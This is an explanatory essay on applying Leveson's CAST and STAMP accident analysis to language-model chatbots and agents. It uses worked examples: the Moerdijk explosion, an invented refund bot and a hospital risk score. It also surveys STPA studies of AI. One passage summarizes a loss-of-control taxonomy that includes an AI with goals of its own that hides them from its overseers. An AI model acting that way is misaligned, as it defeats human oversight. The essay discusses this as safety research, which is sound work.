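# Applying CAST, a systems-theoretic accident analysis method, to failures of language models and AI agents

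## How CAST explains a loss, and the parts of a language-model product

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a method for investigating accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, in which people, software and machinery depend on one another. An analyst using CAST asks why the controls around a system (safety devices, procedures, managers, regulators) did not prevent the loss. The same question makes sense when a chatbot gives a customer false information, or when a software agent deletes a company's data. It is less clear how well CAST works in these cases, because a language model is a different sort of component from a valve or an autopilot.

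CAST is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of how accidents happen. ICAO's *SRM Methodology STPA*, a training document from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, dates STAMP's launch to 2004. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson called for explanations that go beyond blame and include social and organizational factors. Leveson (2011) later developed the theory in a book, *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP is also the basis for STPA, a method engineers use to find hazards before anything goes wrong.

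### Accidents in which no part fails

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of coastal Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. A car parked on a moving ferry meets that condition, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries had each worked as designed, so testing them separately would not have revealed a fault.

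STAMP's central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how the parts interact, so a loss can occur while every part works as designed. STAMP also covers accidents in which parts break, but Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that other causes are growing in number and importance, above all because of software. Software does not wear out, and it typically contributes to a loss by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, and preventing failures is only one part of it.

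A *loss* is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, property damage or leaked information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because engineers control only part of what happens. At a nuclear plant, they cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out. The release is the hazard, and deaths downwind are the loss. A *safety constraint* is a condition the system must meet to avoid the hazard. Analysts usually derive it by inverting the hazard. If the hazard is that two aircraft come too close, the constraint is that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart. Other constraints apply only once the hazard exists. For example, if two aircraft do come too close, someone must detect it and prevent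 a collision.

A *controller* is any person, group or program responsible for enforcing a constraint, such as a pilot, a management team, a regulator or a piece of software. It influences the process below it through *control actions*, such as commands, approvals and rules, and receives information about the state of that process through *feedback*. Its *process model* is its representation of the process. Engineers often call a person's process model a mental model, and in ordinary software it may be stored in variables. Accidents often begin when wrong, late or missing feedback causes the process model to differ from the real state of the process. The controller then does something that would have been sensible if the model had been correct.

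Leveson distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table gives an example of each. Two come from a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, one from the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft, and one from a flight simulator at the University of Graz.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it, and it leads to a hazard | Plant staff at Moerdijk added heat to a reactor that was already too hot |
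| The controller does not give it when safety requires it | The same staff did not use the manual trip switches |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Landing software shut down the Mars Polar Lander's engines 40 meters above the surface |
| The controller keeps it up for too long or too short a time | Pilots in the simulator braked for longer than they needed to and broke the pedals |

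The same pedals hold up in the real aircraft. The simulator's software did not reproduce the slight downward pitch that a pilot feels when an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that feedback the pilots kept braking. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the software, whereas a manager who saw only the broken parts might have blamed the pilots or bought stronger pedals.

### The five parts of CAST

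Leveson set out the procedure in the *CAST Handbook* of 2019, which Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, summarizes in five parts. The Moerdijk explosion is a good case to follow them on, because Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, traced it from the reactor all the way up to the government inspectors. (That analysis uses a shorter list of steps and starts from the control structure, but it covers much the same ground.)

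To assemble the basic information, the analyst first defines the system and its boundary, describes the loss, names the hazards and the constraints, and lists the events without conclusions or blame. At Moerdijk, staff were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid everyone believed would not react with the pellets. It did react, gas formed, and the pressure rose. An automatic protection system then closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which trapped the gas. The reactor exploded, and the pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people. No safety device had failed before the vessels gave way. The analyst also writes down the questions the events raise, such as why the gas outlet stayed closed while the pressure climbed.

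The second part is a model of the *control structure*, a diagram of all the controllers with control actions running down and feedback running up. It shows who had the means to control what at the time of the loss, whether or not anyone obeyed. For Moerdijk, Leveson's diagram includes the physical safety devices, the automated control system and the staff who ran the reactor, Shell's management, and the Dutch authorities.

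In the third part, the analyst records each component's responsibilities, its contribution to the loss, its process model, and the context in which it acted. The aim is to explain why an action seemed right at the time. The Moerdijk staff raised the heat when it was already too high and did not respond to alarms. But they had no training in starting up this plant, and Shell had configured the automated control system for normal running, so it gave them little or no help during a restart. They expected alarms and pressure swings at this stage. They also thought the reactor was warming too slowly, since no instrument showed them the rate of temperature increase.

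The fourth part covers flaws that no single component accounts for: poor communication between controllers, weak safety culture, economic pressure, change over time, and gaps in the *safety information system*, which is how an organization stores and shares what it knows about hazards. Scientists had shown that the Moerdijk catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell installations without an explosion. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether staff followed them.

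The analysis ends with an improvement program, which consists of recommendations, people responsible for carrying them out, and a way to check whether the changes worked. One control Leveson proposes for Moerdijk is an indicator that flags any change in the catalyst, so that a safety assumption cannot stop being true without anyone noticing.

Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's official report and could no longer obtain much of the information that CAST calls for. For example, the board did not explain why the control system provided no help during restarts, and Leveson could not establish whether the people who assessed hazards at Moerdijk had learned of the earlier incidents. Where information was missing, Leveson wrote down the question that an investigator using CAST would have asked. Anyone who analyzes a language-model failure from outside the company is in the same position,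 and often has less information than an official accident report provides.

### Listing events and explaining a loss

Older methods explain an accident as a chain of events. In a standard example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Leveson and Stephanopoulos describe the investigator as working back along the chain to a "root cause" and eliminating it, or putting barriers between the events so that one failure no longer leads to the next.

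CAST begins the same way, with one bounded loss and a list of *proximate events*, those that came just before it. Leveson counts the chain of events as a special case within STAMP. But CAST uses the list to raise questions and explains the loss by showing why the controls were inadequate, whereas a chain model treats the completed list as the explanation. Leveson's 2026 paper distinguishes what happened, the conditions that directly produced it, such as a badly designed valve, and the systemic reasons those conditions existed, such as production pressure or poor feedback. The events are usually unique to one accident, but the systemic reasons recur across an organization or an industry, so correcting them prevents more losses.

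Leveson objects to root causes partly because the point where an investigation stops is arbitrary. An investigator works backward until some event looks like a cause. That event is often a human action, because it is hard to trace causes back through a person's decision. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, calls the appeal of a single cause "root cause seduction". Belief in a single cause gives an illusion of control, while the organization keeps fixing symptoms and having the same accident.

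Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a blog digest of the *CAST Handbook*, illustrates the difference with a software outage in which a customer's requests to a service hung for almost two hours. Support staff traced the fault through stuck threads and corrupted data to one setting, which someone had turned on although it clashed with another. They declared this the root cause, promised to block the combination, and guaranteed that the problem would not recur. Each step of their explanation may have been correct. The post then lists the events again, starting years earlier with a component that developers had built quickly for an early customer, and raises issues that blocking the combination would not fix. Was it normal for engineers to change such settings without consulting anyone? Why did one service wait for another with no time limit? The company's on-call engineer should also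 have received an alert within five minutes, but the company learned of the outage when the customer called.

Looking for a culprit fails for similar reasons. Leveson leaves blame to the courts because punishing a person does not change the conditions in which the action made sense. It also gives everyone else a motive to hide information. Phrases such as "should have" and "could have" suggest hindsight bias, in which the investigator judges a decision using knowledge that nobody had at the time. An analyst may still record that someone made a mistake, but the analysis cannot end there.

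CAST takes time and expertise, and its findings depend on the analyst's choices. The analyst decides where the system ends and how far back the events go. The blog's author, for example, left out the customer's own software, reasoning that the customer was unlikely to be able to improve it. Leveson holds that all accidents have the same root cause, an inadequate control structure, so an analysis is informative only if the analyst can document the particular flaws in that structure. In a thesis on healthcare, *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, Wong (2021) judged CAST the more effective technique for analyzing incidents but found that shortages of time and knowledge hinder its use.

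Most comparative evidence for the underlying theory comes from STPA. Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. In a 2026 paper, Leveson is more guarded about HAZOP, a review method common in the process industry. She writes that there are very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones are methodologically weak. Both accounts come from people who developed the methods.

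### The parts of a language-model product

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, applied all five parts to a machine-learning model that scored patients so that a health system could decide whom to enroll in a care program. The model's only output was a score, and fixed thresholds determined what each score triggered. A language-model product generates open-ended text, and more parties share control over the product.

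A *language model* is a program that continues text, and the company that trains and updates it is the *developer*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model to behave in a particular way, such as like a helpful assistant, by using example conversations and rewarding answers that people or automated graders rate highly. Post-training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights and produces no list of rules to consult, so the developer learns what has changed mainly by testing.

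An *operator* is the company or person that builds a product on the model and configures it, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. (In plant engineering, the word means the staff at the controls.) Developers often operate their own products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The operator steers the model largely through a *system prompt*, standing text instructions placed before anything the *user* types. The model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one long text. It puts the operator's instructions above the user's only to the extent that post-training has made this likely, because no mechanism forces it to.

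*Tools* let a model take actions such as searching the web, running code or changing records in a database. The model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out. A program in which the model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results is an *agent*. The software can also refuse a request, and a limit enforced this way is a *tool permission*. A system prompt that forbids deleting records makes deletion less likely, but if the software gives the agent no way to delete them, it cannot do so however it interprets the prompt.

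The output can also vary when the model, the prompt and the tools stay the same. For each next piece of text, the model computes probabilities for the possible continuations, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*. The same question can therefore get a correct answer one time and a false one the next, so an analyst who reruns a failed conversation may not see the failure again.

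Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines. A customer follows its advice, takes too much of a drug and falls ill. The illness is the loss, the hazard is that the product recommends doses above the safe maximum, and the constraint is that it must never do so. CAST starts from one bounded loss, so it suits a single wrong answer like this better than harm that builds up over months of conversation. The developer can enforce the constraint through post-training, and the pharmacy can enforce it through its system prompt or through software that checks doses before an answer goes out. An unsafe control action might be an instruction the pharmacy never wrote, or a correction the developer released weeks late. If nobody at the pharmacy reads the conversations, its managers will go on believing the assistant is reliable until a customer complains. Their tests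 may have supported that belief, because the assistant can give the right dose in every trial and still give a customer the wrong one.

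## Drawing the control structure of a chatbot or an agent

Three parties had some control over the dose the pharmacy's customer took. The developer trained the model, the pharmacy configured it, and the customer decided whether to follow the model's advice. To draw the control structure, an analyst has to work out what each party could do and know.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of *control*. AI safety researchers often use the word for safeguards that prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to deceive people. In STAMP, the word is used more broadly for applying a constraint to any behavior or process, so a manager's memo counts as control.

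### Starting with a chatbot

Leveson and Thomas place each controller above whatever it controls, so height on the page represents authority. Horizontal arrows show information that is neither a control action nor feedback, such as messages between two teams of equal rank. The diagram leaves out physical connections, so a customer's question needs only one arrow even if it passes through a phone app and several servers.

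An analyst can begin with one controller, one control action and one process. In the pharmacy example, the operator goes at the top, the model goes below it, and the arrow between them is the system prompt. The analyst then uses the pharmacy's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs, as Leveson and Thomas do for aircraft brakes. The unit that pulses the brakes during a skid needs a process model that includes whether the wheels are skidding, so it needs feedback about wheel speed. Similarly, if the pharmacy is responsible for withdrawing an assistant that recommends unsafe doses, its staff must know which doses the assistant recommends. They need samples of the conversations, or an alert from software that checks doses. If they had neither, there was a gap in the control structure.

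The customer also goes above the model, because the customer gives it requests. So does the developer, whose control action is training. Regulators and courts go above both companies. The developer can be a single box at first, as Leveson and Thomas treat two or three pilots as one flight crew, and the analyst can later divide it into management, a training team and a safety team. Labels should be specific, so what the pharmacy sent to the model should be labelled "maximum dose for each medicine" rather than "instructions".

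### Adding tools

An agent's control structure needs another level below the model for the tools, because the model also controls them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) both treat AI systems as controllers and as controlled processes. The model's tool calls are control actions, and the results are feedback. The software that enforces tool permissions sits between the model and the tools.

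Feedback from a tool can mislead an agent. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which staff commanded a valve to move and an indicator showed that it had, although the indicator was wired to detect only whether power had reached the valve. A payment tool has the same flaw if it returns "success" once it has accepted a request, before any money has moved.

The table covers the components of a typical product. Its columns follow a scheme in Leveson's 2026 paper that associates responsibility with the controller, authority with its control actions, and accountability with its feedback. An analyst doing a real CAST would replace the last column with the items listed in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes: the unsafe control actions that occurred, the context, and the flaws in each process model.

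| Component | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback received | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Set and enforce legal duties | Rules, orders, fines | Company safety documents, incident reports, complaints | Sees documents but little of how products behave |
| Developer management | Decide what to release and at what risk | Release decisions, budgets, deadlines, rules for operators | Test summaries, usage and revenue figures | Growth figures arrive faster than safety findings |
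| Training team | Shape the model's behavior | Training examples, rewards, new versions | Test scores, user ratings, sample outputs | Rewards what is easy to measure |
| Safety team | Find hazards before and after release | Required tests, approval or veto, rollback requests | Test results, flagged conversations | Can advise against a release but not stop it |
| Operator | Keep the product within its safety constraints | System prompt, tool permissions, choice of model, shutdown | Conversation logs, tool logs, complaints | Tests once and assumes the behavior will last |
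| System prompt | None of its own | It is itself a control action | None | Vague, contradictory or out of date |
| Model | Carry out tasks within its instructions | Tool calls, and replies that influence the user | Messages, files, tool results | Acts on a false picture of the situation |
| Tool permissions | Keep tool calls within set limits | Allow, refuse or hold a call | Contents of each call, sometimes other records | Enforce the wrong limit |
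| User | State the task and judge the result | Requests, corrections, approvals, stopping | Replies, reports of completed actions | Has no independent way to check the answer |
| Affected third party | Usually none | Usually none, apart from complaints or lawsuits | Often nothing until the harm occurs | Cannot reach anyone able to stop the product |

The regulator's row will be nearly empty for some products. Carlucci and colleagues cite a California law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and a European code of practice that requires them to assess systemic risks. A shop with a chatbot is more likely to deal with consumer law. Leveson includes regulators in the standard diagram but holds only that each responsibility must belong to someone suitable, who need not always be a government regulator.

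### Disputed placements

The system prompt is a control action, and the controller is whoever wrote it. Changing the prompt changes what the model does, but the prompt is not itself a controller, because a controller needs a process model and feedback, and a piece of text has neither. An analyst who drew the prompt as a controller could stop at "the prompt was badly worded" instead of examining who wrote it, what they believed the model would do, and how they tested the wording. A product may also contain instructions from both the developer and the operator, and these need separate arrows because the two companies may not have seen each other's text.

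**The user.** Users instruct the model, but its replies also influence them. Leveson and Thomas do not count every influence as control. Control involves deliberate decisions toward a goal, usually with supervision and authority. A pilot who declares an emergency causes air traffic control to respond, but the pilot has no authority over air traffic control. By this test the user controls the model, within limits. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists three "principals" for its model: Anthropic itself, operators and end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should give priority to the higher one. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".)

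The user also controls something else, such as which tablets to take. The model's replies then serve as feedback, and a false reply can lead the user to do something unsafe. In a long conversation the replies may also change what the user wants, and an analyst could reasonably draw a second arrow for that influence. Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the results much, because the later steps examine both control actions and feedback. But this holds only if the analyst has drawn the link in some form. If the diagram shows users only giving instructions, it leaves out the harm that a reply can do.

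The safety team's position in the control structure depends on its actual authority. If it can stop a release, it goes above the training team. If it can only write to management, its objections are drawn as information, however senior its members are. An analyst has to look at what happened when the team last objected, because an organization chart will not show how much authority it has.

**Third parties** have no authority over the model but belong in the diagram because some losses fall on them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an imaginary assistant that reschedules meetings and emails the invitees. They never instruct the assistant, but they are worse off if it moves a meeting without telling them. The analysis therefore lists the interests of everyone affected before it derives any requirements.

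### Text instructions and enforced permissions

An arrow in the diagram does not guarantee that an instruction will be followed, and Leveson and Thomas add that there are sometimes good reasons to ignore one. System prompts and tool permissions are both controls, but an analyst should mark them differently because they fail in different ways.

A model might not follow a text instruction. OpenAI (2025) states in its Model Spec that the model should obey users and operators except in certain categories, such as some requests that would cause harm. OpenAI also has rules that neither users nor operators can override. These rules outrank an operator's prompt, but they still depend on the model's learned behavior unless separate software also enforces them.

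A tool permission does not depend on what the model has learned. Leveson's distinction between *passive* and *active* controls helps explain how permissions differ. A passive control protects simply by being present. For example, if the circuit for a high-power outlet runs through the door that covers it, opening the door cuts the power. An active control has to detect a condition, measure it, interpret it and respond before the loss occurs, so it has more ways to fail. Never giving an agent a delete function is close to a passive control, while software that inspects each call and refuses the dangerous ones is an active control.

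Doshi and colleagues argue that something independent of the agent should check every tool call before it runs. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. A prompt that forbids private details works only if the model recognizes the appointment as private, and a second model that screens the emails could miss it too. A fixed rule could instead block emails after the assistant has read the event list. This is safer but makes the assistant less useful, a tradeoff the researchers accept.

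They tested the idea with a program that searches a simplified mathematical model of the system for violations. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the assistant reschedule meetings and notify people. The result covers only sequences of limited length and depends on private data being labeled correctly. The team had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

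Tool permissions also control a model's actions much better than its words. They cannot prevent a chatbot from giving bad medical advice, because the reply itself causes the harm. An operator can filter replies, and a simple filter can check something as definite as a maximum dose. For most advice, however, the filter would have to judge meaning, which usually requires another model with its own error rate. When a loss comes from conversation, the analyst will therefore find that the controls are mostly training and text instructions.

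### Separate diagrams for development and operation

Leveson's general diagram has two control structures side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, directly controls only development, but safety also depends on how airlines fly and maintain the aircraft. The manufacturer must tell the airlines what it assumed about operating conditions and how to operate the aircraft safely, and the airlines must report how the aircraft performs.

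For a language model, the development diagram runs from the developer's management through the training and safety teams to the model in training. The feedback is mostly test results and ratings. The operation diagram runs from the operator through the system prompt and permissions to the model in use, and from there to the tools. Even when one company is both developer and operator, the two diagrams are worth keeping separate. A combined diagram would have an arrow from the training team to the model, which could be read to mean that the team can correct the model during a conversation. Training is over by then, and although the developer can still release a new version, restore an old one, add a filter or restrict access, each of these takes time.

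A model update starts in the first diagram and takes effect in the second, where it replaces the model while the operator's prompt, permissions and monitoring stay the same. Carlucci and colleagues call the result "model swap discontinuity", meaning that the model's behavior changes overnight but the monitoring still fits the old version. At Moerdijk, the catalyst's composition changed over years without a new test, whereas an operator may have only days to notice a change of model, or may not know that it happened.

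Leveson uses the term *asynchronous evolution* for parts of a system that change at different rates. For example, when American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, the fighter pilots were using newer jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. In a language-model product, the system prompt can change faster than the model. According to Lawfare, companies may rewrite these prompts rapidly, and most, unlike Anthropic, keep them private. An analyst therefore needs to establish which model and prompt were in use at the time of the loss, because either may have changed since then.

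To stay in control after an update, the operator needs the developer to tell it that the model has changed, what differences the developer already knows about, and which uses it did not test. The operator, in turn, has to send complaints and examples of failures back to the developer. An analyst using CAST checks whether these links existed and whether anyone used them.

### Products built by several companies

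The two diagrams are harder to draw when the parts belong to different companies. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organization and runs on another's computers, while a third company adds filters and its own information. Each party generally sees and controls only its own components.

Their more detailed example, also hypothetical, is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. A company database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. Another company's model writes a therapeutic reply, and the employer receives a formal report on what may have been a moment of stress. Examining any one part would not explain how the employee's message led to that report. Neumann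 and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which it can be impossible to tell which ingredient caused a bad taste.

This creates a problem for CAST, which begins by defining the system's boundary. An analyst who draws the boundary around the operator alone can make recommendations that the operator can carry out, but treats the model's behavior as fixed. A wider boundary includes the developer's decisions, but an outside analyst may know almost nothing about them. Leveson allows an analyst to work on part of a structure and treat the rest as its environment, provided that the analyst first defines the hazards for the whole system. It therefore seems best to draw every company whose decisions could have prevented the hazard, analyze in detail those with usable records, and list the unanswered questions for the others.

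Contracts and terms of use also belong in the diagram. A developer can usually set rules for operators and cut off those who break them, so it goes above the operator in that respect. An operator's complaint is normally feedback, because the operator cannot order the developer to retrain a model. The operator can switch to another supplier, though this may take months.

Leveson illustrates poor coordination between organizations or teams with the loss of a rocket carrying a Milstar military satellite. The cause was a typing error in data that the rocket's software used for steering. Each group involved in testing thought another group was testing the software with the actual data, but none was. The same misunderstanding can happen with language-model products. For example, the developer tests the model without the operator's prompt, the operator tests the prompt on one version of the model,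 and nobody tests the combination after an update.

Any diagram drawn from outside these companies will contain guesses. In a worked CAST example on MIT OpenCourseWare, the analysts of a process-industry accident captioned their control structure "almost surely incorrect" and explained that they had inferred some of the responsibilities. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different structures from the same sources, but they defend the method because others can inspect its judgments. Documents such as the Model Spec help show what the developer intended, but not how the model behaved, and they may not apply to the model in question. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit the document.

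### An invented example: a shop's refund bot

In this invented case, an online kitchenware shop runs a support bot on another company's model. The bot can look up orders and issue refunds. Its system prompt tells it to refund customers who have returned an item. The refund software rejects any payment above €100.

On a Thursday, the developer replaces the model with a new version under the same name. On Friday evening, the bot refunds a customer who has printed a return label but has not sent anything back. The customer describes this on a forum, and others try it. In total, the bot makes 38 such refunds, worth €2,900, before the shop's manager reads the weekly figures on Monday morning and turns off refunds.

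The loss is the money. The hazard is that the shop pays refunds for goods it has not received, and the constraint is that it must not do so. A second constraint applies if the first one fails: staff must detect wrongful refunds and stop more from going out. The operation diagram has these links:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model version | Updates, rollbacks | General test scores, reports from operators |
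| Shop manager | Bot and refund software | System prompt, €100 limit, turning refunds off | Weekly refund total, complaints |
| Customer | Conversation with the bot | Refund requests | Replies, payments received |
| Model | Order lookup and refund tools | Lookups, refund calls | Order status, payment result |
| Refund software | Payments | Accept or reject a refund | Amount requested |

The development diagram adds the developer's management, training team and safety team. The shop knows nothing about how they reached their decisions.

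**The model** issued refunds when the warehouse had no record of a return. Apart from the customer's word, the only information the model received about the return was the order lookup's status, "return started", which the shop's system sets as soon as a customer prints a label.

The refund software worked as its designers intended. The shop had worried about a single very large mistaken payment, so it limited the size of each refund. Each of the 38 refunds was under €100, and the software had no access to warehouse records.

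The manager left refunds on all weekend because they received no information that would have prompted a different decision. They also believed that the bot asked for a tracking number before paying. The bot had done so in all 50 of the shop's test conversations in the spring, but nobody had instructed it to. The old model happened to behave that way, and the shop had come to rely on it.

The developer had trained the new version to ask fewer unnecessary questions and said so in the release notice. The notice went to the email address of a contractor who had left the shop. The developer expected operators to retest their products after an update, but the shop assumed an update wouldn't change its bot's behavior.

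Some of the customers were dishonest, and the shop may try to recover its money from them. But their dishonesty does not explain why the bot paid 38 times, or why the shop found out only on Monday.

Adding the tracking number to the prompt would probably prevent most wrongful refunds, but the shop would still depend on the model to follow the instruction every time, and a customer can invent a number. Doshi and colleagues sort rules for tool calls into four types, which suggest a stronger design. The refund software blocks any refund for which the warehouse has no registered return, requires an entry in the accounts after every refund, allows small refunds on registered returns without approval, and asks a member of staff to confirm unusual cases, such as goods that arrive damaged. Few cases should need confirmation, because people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

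Under the new rule, honest customers will wait longer for their money, and someone must handle parcels that go missing in the post. The manager also needs a daily comparison of refunds with returns. If the developer offers a fixed model version, the manager should move to it, so that an update takes effect only after the shop has repeated its tests. To check the block, staff can use a trial account to ask the bot for a refund on an item that hasn't been returned. The payment should fail even if the bot agrees to make it.

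## What published systems-theoretic studies of AI have done so far

The shop's refund bot is an invented example. The closest published analysis of a real AI incident is a CAST by Walsh and Schulker of the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon University research center funded by the US Department of Defense. It examines a patient-scoring model, not a language model. Most other systems-theoretic work on AI uses STPA, which analyzes how losses could happen rather than explaining one that has.

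### A CAST of a hospital risk score

Walsh and Schulker presented a first version of their study in March 2025, with Tim Davison as a third author, and a nearly identical one in September. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. They selected incidents in which AI played a meaningful role and someone suffered or nearly suffered tangible harm, and coded 100 of them in STAMP's terms.

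Walsh and Schulker arrived at 7 losses and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, mainly from AI systems that move, and the usual hazard was that the system came too close to something. People also lost their freedom, income or benefits, mainly because of software that supports decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions and the remedies may be. If so, an analyst can borrow losses and hazards from other industries. The counts do not show how common each loss is in general, because the selection relied on a classification that covers only part of the database.

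Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) then applied CAST to Incident 124 in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The incident involved a care program for patients with complex needs, which had limited places because it was expensive. Developers trained a model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile entered the program automatically, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation. A later study found that Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their claims were low and the model underestimated how ill they were. Kroll, Smart and colleagues add that the developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure was hiding it.

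Walsh and Schulker name the loss as death or injury, and the hazard as a failure to enroll high-risk patients. They examine four components:

| Component | Responsibility | Contribution to the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | Could not see how the model worked, and had no feedback on its effects |
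| Machine-learning engineers | Build a model that does this | Chose the stand-in | Knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure, and had no feedback from use |
| Model | Assign patients with complex needs to the program | Left some of them out | Predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the program | Left some of them out | The model assigned patients automatically, and the doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |

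Three flaws concern the structure as a whole. The model had a lot of authority over enrollment. It could instead have given doctors a recommendation or audited their decisions, although this would help only if the doctors did not share its bias. Nobody received feedback on how its decisions turned out, such as the number of chronic conditions among enrolled patients. And the administrators and doctors did not know how the model calculated its scores, although they knew things about the patients that could have improved the model.

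Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

1. Include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the model.
2. Train the model to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Publish anonymized results, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see how the model treats different groups.
4. Try other ways of dividing the work between the model and the doctors.

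The analysis is only an outline, and some of its answers are incomplete. For example, "trusted the model" doesn't explain why the doctors trusted it. The engineers supposedly had no better measure of need, but the second recommendation offers one. The diagram includes no regulator or insurer because the analysis is limited to the health system. The case also lacks one of the main difficulties of language models, since patients couldn't give the model instructions.

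### STPA of language models and agents

In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) analyzed a proposed system for answering questions about military planning orders, which can be over 100 pages long. The system converts text into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and uses them to retrieve relevant passages for the language model. Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions. Only four involve the language model itself: giving a false answer, answering too late, not answering, and revealing something it should not. Seven involve embedding and retrieval, and six involve access, delivery and human oversight. Anyone investigating a wrong answer would therefore need to know which passages the system retrieved.

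Schulker also compared the list with available ways of measuring language models, and found that the research literature at the time did not help measure cybersecurity and information-security risks. The talk reports no test of a running system. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2025) has since written reusable hazard scenarios for systems of this kind, such as a poor answer that nobody detects. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to study language models in safety-critical work. They recommend validation and training for engineers, but note that these measures still need to be evaluated in practice.

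The taxonomy that Barrett and colleagues published in December 2025 is much broader and classifies the ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. It starts from a simple loop with a human controller, a process that includes an AI, and channels for commands and feedback. For each part, a table lists what could go wrong and which characteristic of AI would contribute. For example, the controller may be too slow, may depend on the system too much to switch it off, may relax a safety rule because no accident has happened yet, or may misjudge what the AI can do. Other entries describe an AI that has goals of its own and hides them.

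Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent flags bomb threats in private chats, and found it straightforward to use. In one scenario, staff add a keyword to the agent's instructions and its overall accuracy unexpectedly falls. They did not compare the table with other methods or cover systems with several agents or people who deliberately undermine the controls. They also left out the managers and regulators above the human controller, to whom CAST devotes much of its effort. The table could still prompt an investigator to ask what staff believed about a model's abilities. However, investigators should not record "deception" in a CAST analysis without evidence, because an agent that ignores a command may have misread it.

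In their January 2026 paper on the calendar assistant, Doshi and colleagues derived their rules by asking what each affected person values and treating its violation as a loss. A leak is a loss because the user values privacy, and so is a late notice, because the invitees value prompt notice. They turned these losses into requirements, and then into statements precise enough for a program to check. One statement requires the assistant to email each attendee directly after every change to an event. They propose that every tool supply the labels these checks need, which state which data are private and what the tool can do.

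They limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. They have not yet tested it with real tools or measured how much the requests for confirmation would tire users. Their steps do not include drawing a control structure, so the analysis leaves out the companies behind the agent. The written rules would still be useful after a loss, because an investigator could compare them with the agent's log to find the first violation.

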